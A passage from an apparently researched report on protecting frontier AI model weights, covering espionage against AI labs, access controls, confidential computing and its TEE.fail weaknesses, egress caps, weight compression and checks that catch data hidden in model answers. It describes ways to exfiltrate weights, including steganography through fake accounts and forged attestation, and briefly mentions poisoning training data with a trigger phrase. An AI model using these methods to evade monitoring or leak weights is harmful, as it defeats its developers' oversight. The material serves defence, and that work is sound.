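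The 12-hour and 72-hour figures come from the intruders, whose firms both sell security work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each confirmed the main facts. A small team with limited time would have ranked near the bottom of RAND's 2024 scale. In these two cases, such teams, with help from AI, got into the internal systems of the companies that make the most advanced models.

### Approaches to staff

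Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarizes a New York Times investigation, published in December 2026, into spying on American technology firms. The newspaper traced operations to Russia, the Gulf states and competing companies as well as China. Its reporters read court records and interviewed more than 20 former law enforcement officials, employees and security experts.

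Early in the year, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown and shared his interest in climbing. He turned down dinner but met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported the coincidences to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy. A member of the team said that suspected attempts to win over or seduce employees for information had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at the AI division. Some companies had discussed keeping single men away from international conferences.

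The doubling is one person's estimate of suspected cases, given without a starting number, and it might partly reflect employees having learned to report such meetings. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances in the 2025 fiscal year, up about 7 per cent from the year before. That figure covers much more than AI, but it does show that officials record thousands of attempts, while very few reach a court.

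The investigation also found that the Trump administration had dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. In February 2024 the strike force's leaders had promised to make AI its top priority, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). The White House rejected the criticism and said counterintelligence arrests had risen by 42 per cent in 2025.

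Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on model training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a podcast interview after leaving Anthropic in September 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident China already has spies at both companies. He concluded that slowing down would let China catch up and that a large American lead offers little protection, because China could steal the advances at any time. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports no evidence for his figure. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. The claim could cast suspicion on many innocent people, since researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States in one count by the think tank MacroPolo.

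Coxon's claim is plausible as a guess about what a capable state would do. RAND estimated that a top-priority state operation would have more than an 80 per cent chance of getting an agent hired. Coxon's confidence adds little to that estimate unless he saw something he has not described. An agent on the staff would still have to gain access to the weights.

### What the absence of a confirmed theft proves

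How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would have been to come out. Call that chance d, and let p be the probability that a theft has happened, as judged before taking the silence into account. Bayes' rule then gives

P(theft | no public confirmation) = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose someone initially puts the probability that a theft has occurred at 50 per cent, and no theft has been reported. If a theft by criminals had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If a theft by a careful intelligence service had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of disclosure for either kind of attacker.

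The known cases suggest why thefts by states may stay hidden. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell their victim, and anyone who posts a stolen model online makes the theft public. Researchers like those at Cathedral and Hacktron AI disclose their break-ins because they want credit for their work. Ding was discovered after he advertised his plans to investors. A state that steals weights to use them privately has no such reason to reveal itself, and it has good reason to stay hidden because it may want to steal the next model too. RAND's government experts thought that most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

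Even when a company detects a theft, it may not disclose it. Disclosure can frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits and show other attackers where to look. OpenAI, for example, decided that it did not need to tell the public or the FBI about the 2023 intrusion. A government that learns of a theft through spying may also keep quiet to protect its source.

Other pressures favour disclosure. Many employees of AI companies are willing to speak out against their employers, and insiders revealed the 2023 intrusion. American firms and officials also have an interest in publicising Chinese theft, which would support their case for government help and tighter controls. These pressures make it harder to hide a theft that many employees know about, but they don't expose thefts that the company never noticed.

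More than a year passed before the public heard about the OpenAI intrusion, and Ding had been copying files for many months before Google noticed. The lack of a confirmed theft as of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that none happened in 2026 than that none happened in 2023 or 2024.

Nobody has shown a rival's model to be a stolen copy, which is separate evidence against theft by rivals. This evidence is meaningful where the rival publishes its model, as many Chinese developers do, because a developer that suspected theft could download the model and compare it with its own weights. Further training would reduce the resemblance, but a thief would have to alter the model a good deal to be sure of hiding its origin. American companies have scrutinized their Chinese competitors and have complained mostly about distillation. A firm that already held the weights would have less reason to run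 a large campaign to collect the model's answers.

The same test cannot detect a copy that stays inside an intelligence service or military laboratory. It also would not reveal a thief who studied the weights to learn how the victim had trained them and then built a different model.

The public record is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has stolen and released a leading closed model, and that no major competitor is openly selling one. It provides very little evidence about whether a leading state has taken a copy for itself. Estimates of that risk have to be based on such a state's motives and capabilities, and on how well the weights are guarded.

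## Controlling access to the weights

Programs read a model's weights during training, during research and whenever a customer asks a question, and a thief could exploit any of these uses to steal the weights. Few people need to read the weights directly, so a firm can let staff and customers use a model without letting them copy it.

### The life of a weight file

During training, the weights are held in the chips' memory, and the training program changes them at every step. Engineers need to start the program, monitor measurements such as the error, and restart it when a chip fails, but they rarely need to open a checkpoint. Administrators who control a machine's operating system can normally read everything in its memory. On rented machines, this may include the cloud provider's staff.

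A program loads a stored checkpoint when training resumes, and occasionally someone has to send a copy to another data centre. No person needs to read the checkpoint itself.

Research is the hardest stage to restrict. Researchers may train the model further, look for bugs, or do interpretability work, which involves examining the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. RAND notes that many existing workflows and tools, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give the user full access to the weights.

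When the model goes on sale, the firm loads copies of the weights onto many internet-facing servers. No employee needs to read the weights on those servers, but this stage has more copies than any other.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest control is to keep the weights in a few central places. At SL3, RAND would not let researchers make extra copies for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve new copies, and each approval would cover a fixed number. Limiting copies protects against a thief who steals a laptop or finds a forgotten server. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines. She guessed that most frontier developers were then between SL2 and SL3, based on her dealings with the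 companies, which do not publish such information.

Least privilege is the SL1 rule that people get only the access their job requires. It limits what an outsider can do with one stolen account and how many insiders could steal the weights. At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits its output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Permissions expire unless people renew them.

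RAND's experts disagreed more about how many people should have access to the weights than about most other topics. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

At SL3 the firm vets the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights again every six months. It also teaches staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. SL4 adds checks like those of the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Thiergart thinks government security clearance is too slow for AI firms, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens.

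### Approval by two people

Two-party authorisation means nobody can take a sensitive step alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's process. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. The control is meant to stop a lone insider or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

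A rough calculation shows why it works well together with a short access list. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working for a thief. Among n people, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which comes to about 99 per cent for 1,000 people, 39 per cent for 100 and 10 per cent for 20. If the theft takes two accomplices, the probability that the list contains two falls to about 9 per cent for 100 people and under 0.5 per cent for 20. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and the independence is a generous assumption, since a state that knows it needs two recruits will look for two. The calculation also assumes that an honest colleague always refuses a bad request. Colleagues do each other favours, though, as the one who allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge did.

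The rule must also cover the software that enforces it, because an insider could otherwise rewrite the access program instead of requesting access through it. At SL3, RAND therefore requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no override. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that someone who has hijacked two employees' machines cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

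AI agents weaken this control. Gekker and colleagues point out that a second reviewer helps because two people know different things and make different mistakes. Two agents with similar training are likely to share blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. If each reviewer misses one bad change in ten, two reviewers whose errors are independent will both miss one in a hundred, while two who always make the same errors will still miss one in ten. Firms have already begun to use AI as a reviewer. In May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, to avoid slowing its engineers down.

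### Allow-lists and logs

An allow-list names the programs that may run on a machine, and the machine blocks everything else. It is meant to stop an outsider who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious file. Anthropic uses allow-lists on employees' devices alongside monitoring software, and claims only that the combination stops less sophisticated malware. An allow-list does little against an insider who uses approved tools. It is also hard to apply strictly to AI work, because the popular machine-learning platforms depend on so much outside code that RAND doubts they would pass a thorough review. Securing them or writing replacements would take a very large effort.

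Logs record who accessed the weights and when. From SL2 onwards, the log accepts new entries but no edits, and at SL4 the entries travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder cannot erase them. Software looks for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in traffic, and staff read a sample of the records. SL3 also calls for decoys, known as honeypots, which could include a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open. RAND says many experts believe honeypots do not work.

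An alert is most useful if it comes before the copying finishes. Reading the logs a week later will not get the weights back, though it may identify the thief, and the risk of being identified may deter employees.

### Using a model without reading it

The controls so far determine who gets access to the weights, while a narrow interface limits what those people can do with them. The interface is a program that stands between the user and the weights and offers only a few operations. RAND describes three designs and requires every route to the weights at SL3 to use at least one of them or something equally strong.

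In the first design, users can call only functions that the security team has checked. Customers can send text to the model and receive text back. Researchers who train the model further could use two functions, neither of which returns the weights. One takes an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes the researcher's correction to that output, works backwards through the model, and returns the matching correction to the input.

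Such functions are hard to check, since even one that returns a single weight at a time can expose the whole model if someone calls it for every weight. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own formula for the model's error, because an engineer could easily use one to extract the weights.

The second design lets researchers run any code they like but caps the total amount of data that can leave. The third puts the weights on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Researchers can read the weights freely, since they cannot carry much out in their heads or on paper. This design suits the most open-ended work, such as interpretability, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

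The first design gives the strongest protection and the least freedom, so a firm will probably need more than one design. Narrow interfaces also make the number of people with access somewhat less contentious, because a researcher who can only query a model adds much less risk than one who can read the file.

### A researcher tries to copy a checkpoint

A researcher at a hypothetical firm with ordinary good security, roughly SL1, has worked on the current model for a year and has decided to take a late checkpoint to a competitor. The team keeps its checkpoints in shared storage that every member can read.

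A firm can authenticate its users and encrypt its weights and still lose a checkpoint to an authorised researcher. The researcher logs in with a genuine password and phone code, and the storage system decrypts the file, as it does for any authorised user. Over several nights, the researcher copies the checkpoint to another machine inside the company and from there to a drive. The log records every step, but it also records dozens of colleagues reading the same files that week, so nobody has a reason to look at the researcher's entries.

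Now suppose the firm has added two-person approval and a narrow interface. The researcher has no standing access and has to ask for it. A request to copy the file would go to a senior executive and look strange, so the researcher asks to test the checkpoint, saying the newest version has become worse at mathematics. A colleague finds this plausible and approves access for the afternoon.

The approval lets the researcher send test questions through the interface and receive answers, but the interface has no function for reading the weights file. The researcher could try to add one, but a second person would have to approve the code change. Running other code on the weights would need separate permission, and that code would run in an environment that limits how much it can output.

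The colleague in this story didn't spot the thief, but the theft failed because the approval covered only harmless operations. Without the narrow interface, the checkpoint would have been stolen that afternoon despite two-person approval. Two-person approval was also needed to keep the researcher from rewriting the interface.

An accomplice who reviews code could still defeat the arrangement, and so could a flaw in the interface or an administrator who can read the machine's memory directly. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The researcher in this example is a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's two-party control should make such a theft harder, but the company did not claim that its defences would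 stop one.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects the stored file from a thief who steals a disk or gets into the storage system without the key. Encryption in transit protects the file from anyone tapping the line as it moves between machines. Both are standard, and RAND asks for them at SL1 and for longer keys at SL2, with the keys kept in a separate management system.

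Neither protects the weights while the model is running. The chips need the unencrypted numbers for their calculations, so the server decrypts the file and holds the weights in memory, where the machine's administrator, or an intruder with administrator privileges, can read them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights at this stage.

1. The server starts the model's program inside a sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware prevents all other software on the machine from reading it, including the operating system, and encrypts the memory it uses. Newer processors can seal a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, so firms can move existing programs in without rewriting them.
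2. The hardware measures the code. It computes a short fingerprint from the program and its settings, and any change to either produces a different fingerprint.
3. The firm's key server, on another machine, asks for proof. It sends a random number, and the processor replies with a report that contains the number, the fingerprint and the version of its own internal software. The processor signs the report with a secret key that the key server can trace back to the chip maker. This is remote attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
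4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it sends the key for the weights to the sealed environment, which decrypts them and starts to answer questions.

RAND asks for a stricter version, in which the environment generates the key and the key never leaves the environment. It also asks that the approved program be unable to output anything except the model's answers, because attestation only establishes which program is running. If the approved program has a function that prints the weights, its fingerprint will still match and the key server will release the key.

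Engineers also have to close other gaps in the proof. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* explains that a report describes an environment but doesn't prove that the connection leads to it. Unless the designer ties the report to the connection, the key could go to the wrong machine. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that a full virtual machine keeps loading new software as it runs, so a fingerprint taken at startup can go out of date. Newer designs keep measuring as more software loads.

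### What the sealed processor assumes

With confidential computing, the firm no longer has to trust the machine's administrator, but it has to trust the chip maker to have designed the chip's protections correctly and kept its signing keys secret. Most designs also assume that an attacker will not tamper with the hardware. In 2024 RAND called for protection against physical attack and noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not provide it.

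Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix tested the physical assumption with an attack called *TEE.fail*. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that they had built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data always produces the same scrambled text, which SC Media identifies as the weakness. The researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors on fully updated machines, in some cases including the key that signs attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use such a key to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing as well, and run AI programs without its protection.

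The stolen signing key matters most for model weights, because an attacker can use it to forge the report in step 3. A key server that relies on the report alone will then send the decryption key to an ordinary machine. The attacker may not have to enter the AI firm's data centre, because the signature identifies a genuine chip and not its owner. A signing key taken from a server the attacker bought could work just as well, unless the key server also checks who owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes such a check, in which an organisation, as well as the chip maker, vouches for the machine. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

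An attacker does not always need to touch the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor. The researchers ran their own code on an outdated version of the chip's security software and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Reports from such a chip can no longer prove that its owner has installed the fixes.

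Despite these attacks, confidential computing is still useful against a curious cloud employee or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. But the attacks make it a poor defence by itself against someone with physical access to the machines, and RAND's OC4 attackers include specialists in physical operations. A firm that uses it against states therefore also has to guard the building and accept attestation reports only from machines it can account for.

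Adoption is also incomplete. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for production. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues described joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customers' requests, but still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different makers have no common attestation format, and engineers struggle to investigate faults inside an environment they cannot inspect. Most of the effort has gone into serving finished models, and much less into training, which handles the same weights along with the data and methods behind them.

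### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more drastic solution, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. Banks and other firms already keep encryption keys in similar devices called hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. A secure weight module would likewise run the model on request without revealing its weights.

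The module's main advantage over a sealed processor is simplicity. Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and would support only the operations needed to run a model. It would keep the weights in write-once memory, separate from the memory for questions and answers, with fixed circuits between the two. A separate monitor would raise an alarm at any invalid operation, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that such a simple chip behaves as intended, though such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

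Nobody has built a security module of this kind. Existing modules contain fairly simple circuits, whereas this one would need the power of a full GPU. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest that it should slow the model by less than 10 per cent. They leave open who would hold the keys, and how a firm could update the device without making it briefly vulnerable.

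A module that only runs finished models would not protect checkpoints during training or meet the needs of researchers who have to look inside a model. Its outputs would still reveal information about the model, so a competitor could attempt distillation without opening the device. Nobody has worked out which operations such a device can safely perform on AI models, as cryptographers did over decades for devices that hold keys.

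## Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who gets past every access control still has to move the weights out of the data centre. This is slower than most digital theft, because a frontier model's file runs to a terabyte or more, while emails, passwords and source code are small. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that AI developers should exploit this difference by capping how much data can leave, which is called an egress limit. If all data leaving a group of servers has to pass through one link that can carry only a set amount per day, even an intruder who controls every server behind the link cannot copy the model out any faster than that.

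The time a thief needs is

T = S ÷ (c × r)

where S is the size of the file, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it, and r is the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. A 1-terabyte file leaving at 1 megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the thief first compresses the file tenfold, it takes about 1.2 days.

The benefit of a longer T depends on what the firm does with the time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. If the copying ends before anyone can react, detecting it achieves little. If it takes days or weeks, the security team has a chance to stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

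In May 2025, Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among the measures that protect its weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights, so that the weights stay inside even if the other defences fail. The limit can be very tight for machines used only for research, because test results take up far less space than a model, but it is much harder to set for machines that serve the public.

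### Why a cap weakens as a service grows

A firm cannot set the cap below the amount of data it has to send to customers. If a service produces 100 billion tokens a day and each takes about 2 bytes, it sends out 0.2 terabytes a day. With the cap set at that level, a thief who could use all of it would need five days to take a 1-terabyte model. If business grows tenfold and the model stays the same size, the cap has to rise tenfold too, and the thief needs only half a day.

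Large services may already send out too much text for a cap on outgoing data to work on its own. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte, so a cap alone would delay theft of the weights by about one day. A reader who replied to the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the output of a single data centre. These are rough guesses by outsiders. The reader, for example, started from published totals of tokens processed and assumed that a tenth were output.

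Greenblatt had expected the ratio to be better for a developer's best model. He reasoned that a firm planning to generate far more text than it used in training would do better to spend more on training, so the numbers of output tokens and parameters might be similar. Someone defending the idea in the discussion under his post called this comparable scale "a core assumption". Greenblatt later added a note that the idea looked somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models. Newer models partly offset this by doing much of their work in long chains of reasoning, which the firm doesn't have to send to the user.

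A thief who used the whole cap on outgoing data would soon be noticed, because customers would stop getting answers. To stay hidden, the thief has to use the spare capacity that the firm keeps for busy periods, or hide data inside real answers. But if the weights can be copied out in a few hours, the thief may not care about being noticed.

The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving all servers that hold a copy of the weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. A per-server limit that looks strict would hardly delay that thief.

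Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to steal the weights physically. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that serious work on compressing answers and restricting uploads would provide a useful defence, even without strong guarantees.

### Compressing the answers

Compressing the answers lets a firm lower the cap without serving fewer customers. The firm puts identical copies of a small model, one that nobody needs to protect, on both sides of the link. The small model predicts each token of the answer, and the link carries only the information needed to correct its predictions. A token to which the small model gave probability p costs about

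−log₂ p bits

so a token it thought 90 per cent likely costs 0.15 bits, and one it thought had a one-in-a-thousand chance costs about 10. Standard compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size. Language models can reduce familiar text, such as Wikipedia articles, to about a tenth.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well compression works on text written by AI. According to Rinberg's summary, a general-purpose small model compressed chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their size, and add-ons trained on particular subjects reduced this to 9 per cent. Answers to mathematics and coding problems shrank to about 3 per cent when the large model was first asked to rewrite them as briefly as possible. For a service that sends out a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal a 1-terabyte model would rise from one day to about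 5.5, 11 and 33 days respectively, if all the service's traffic compressed that well.

They also tried a more extreme method, in which the small model attempts a problem and then sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected servers. The small model closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But on several of the tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from letting it work on the problem for longer. Rinberg says the method is not ready for use in a real service.

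### Compressing the weights

Thieves can use compression too. When a firm compresses a model for its own use, the model still has to run quickly and well, which in practice limits the reduction to about fourfold. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more compression this allows.

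They consider a thief who has taken over a server that answers the public but cannot enter the building. The firm inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. The rate in the formula above then becomes

r = E × N × s

where E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the firm has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, the chance that the theft succeeds is (1 − p)ᵀ, with T in days.

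The example model resembles GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters that take up 3.6 terabytes. The thief runs 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can hide data in a tenth of the output. The times below follow from those assumptions.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
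| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the thief uses text alone and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being detected each day, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent. This result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess. At 1 per cent per day, a thief with compressed weights succeeds only about 15 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch, and that someone might notice the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines.

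The kind of output matters as much as compression. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble images and speech for users. The link out of the model's servers would then need to carry only text.

#### How much quality the thief loses

Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compressed each model from its original 16 bits per parameter, restored it, and trained it a little more. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

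| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though it works out at about 14-fold. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, also reported the 16-fold figure. The training used to repair the compressed model took a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair training, so the exam knowledge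 must have survived in the compressed file. But the compressed model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the small drop on MMLU understates the damage.

The larger model fared much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the loss. At the two milder compression levels, the new method scored about the same as an existing one.

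The abstract reports 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The exam results support only the bottom of that range, and only for the smaller model. The higher figures come from measuring how closely compressed weights match the originals. By that measure, larger models seem easier to compress, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold. But the team did not run full evaluations of the Llama models, so nobody knows whether such a copy would work. Frontier models are also far larger than any model in these tests. A firm setting an egress limit should probably assume that a thief can compress weights at least tenfold, but there is little evidence for an exact number.

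#### Three ways of changing the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. One was to train the model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the difficulty by only 3 to 10 per cent.

In the second, the server keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. This is possible because some parts of a model matter only through their product. If A and B are two such blocks of weights and O is any invertible matrix, then

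(A × O) × (O⁻¹ × B) = A × B

and the server can pick a new O every few minutes. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo much of the disguise, because the product stays the same. They restored a single layer cheaply, although restoring a whole model at once proved much harder. They concluded that the method is not sufficient alone.

The third defence, a forensic watermark, helps trace a theft but does not prevent it. The firm makes tiny changes to one layer that encode when and where that copy of the weights was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without error after training the model further. They preferred this defence because it works and adds little overhead, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove the mark. A thief who compresses the weights heavily alters nearly all of them, which might damage the mark. Even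 if the mark survives, the firm cannot read it while the thief keeps the copy private.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A firm can also lower r by making it harder to hide data in answers. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This would catch crude methods, such as sending the weights as long strings of digits, but not a thief who encodes data by choosing between "big" and "large", since both are ordinary words.

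Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues check whether the model should have chosen "big" or "large" in that answer. The program picks each token from the model's probabilities using random numbers, which are generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

1. The firm records every question and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and recomputes the choices with a trusted copy of the model.
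3. The server scores each token by how likely an uncompromised system would have been to produce it, and the security team investigates suspicious patterns.

Harmless numerical differences complicate this. Computers round off numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a chip adds depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. This rarely affects the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the tests this was possible for about 2 per cent of tokens. One changed token would also change the rest of a regenerated answer. The checking server therefore reads the answer the customer received and tests each token given the ones before it.

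A thief can hide data in the near-ties, but not much. If the checker would accept n different tokens at some point, the thief's choice there conveys at most

log₂ n bits

which is nothing when only one token is acceptable and one bit when there are two. If 2 per cent of positions offer two acceptable tokens, the thief gets an average of 0.02 bits per token. A free choice among 100,000 tokens would provide nearly 17 bits.

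The measured bound is looser because the scores are imperfect. In experiments with Qwen3-30B, about 0.1 per cent of properly generated tokens received the worst possible score. The team therefore treats a low-scoring token more leniently if the model had ranked it among its most likely choices. With this change, a thief could hide less than 0.5 per cent of the data the text could otherwise carry, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

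That estimate is cautious because it is based on the thief using every answer the service sends. A thief who had to collect the data through fake accounts would need far longer. But the estimate doesn't include compression. If the thief could shrink the weights 14-fold, the theft would take about two weeks instead of 200 days.

The bound also comes from tests on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, not from a mock theft. A thief could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft the text.

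False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The paper puts their rate below 1 per cent in its abstract and at 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, almost every 500-token answer would contain a false alarm at 1 per cent, and about one in 20 would at 0.01 per cent. A security team would have to look for patterns across many answers, and the paper leaves open how to combine the scores. The right method would depend on how the thief sends the data, which might be spread over many users or all come from one machine.

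#### What checking costs

A model writes an answer one token at a time but can read a finished one in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster. Rechecking every answer would therefore take very roughly a tenth to a third of the computing power used to write them.

Checking a random sample of messages takes much less work than checking them all. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes sends 500 million messages. If 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000, or 0.02 per cent of the traffic, would include about 1,000 of these. Sampling reveals a theft in progress, but only after some of the data has left. To prevent that, the firm would have to delay answers until the checker had approved them.

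The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the firm must protect. This server can be slower and more isolated than the servers that face customers, so it should be easier to defend.

### Thefts that avoid the limit

Both methods depend on a monitor the thief has not corrupted. An egress limit fails if an intruder can reprogram the device that enforces it or find a connection the firm forgot to count. Checking answers requires more trust, because the checking software, the records and the random selection must all be sound. A thief who could predict which answers would be checked could hide the weights in the others. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also assume that data leaves only in the content of the answers and not, for example, in tiny variations in their timing. A simple hardware cap has fewer parts that can fail, which is a good reason to keep one even if a firm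 also checks answers.

Greenblatt points out that instead of stealing the weights, an intruder who controls the servers could run the model there, without the developer's monitoring, for as long as the break-in lasts. He thinks this is probably much less harmful than losing the weights, but still dangerous.

Neither method stops an employee or a burglar from carrying out a disk. Greenblatt would still consider it a big win if upload limits made physical theft the only option, because someone would then have to enter the building and leave with the weights.

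## Protecting data centres, suppliers and automated staff

Limits on outgoing data do not stop an intruder who wants to damage a model rather than steal it. Security specialists distinguish three kinds of harm: breaches of confidentiality (copying data), integrity (altering data or programs) and availability (stopping the work). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names sabotage and manipulation of the company's models alongside theft.

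### Copying, altering and stopping

Linwei Ding's uploads from Google breached only confidentiality. Google still had all its files, and its data centres kept running.

An intruder who attacks integrity might change the stored weights, or add documents to the training data so that the finished model writes faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears. A firm can detect changes to a stored file with a fingerprint like the one used in remote attestation, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Fingerprints help less during training, when the weights change at every step, and they cannot show whether the training data was sound.

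Hugging Face had to check for this kind of harm in July 2026, after an intruder entered its internal systems. Many people download models from the site, so an altered copy could have spread widely. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said the company had verified its published software packages as clean.

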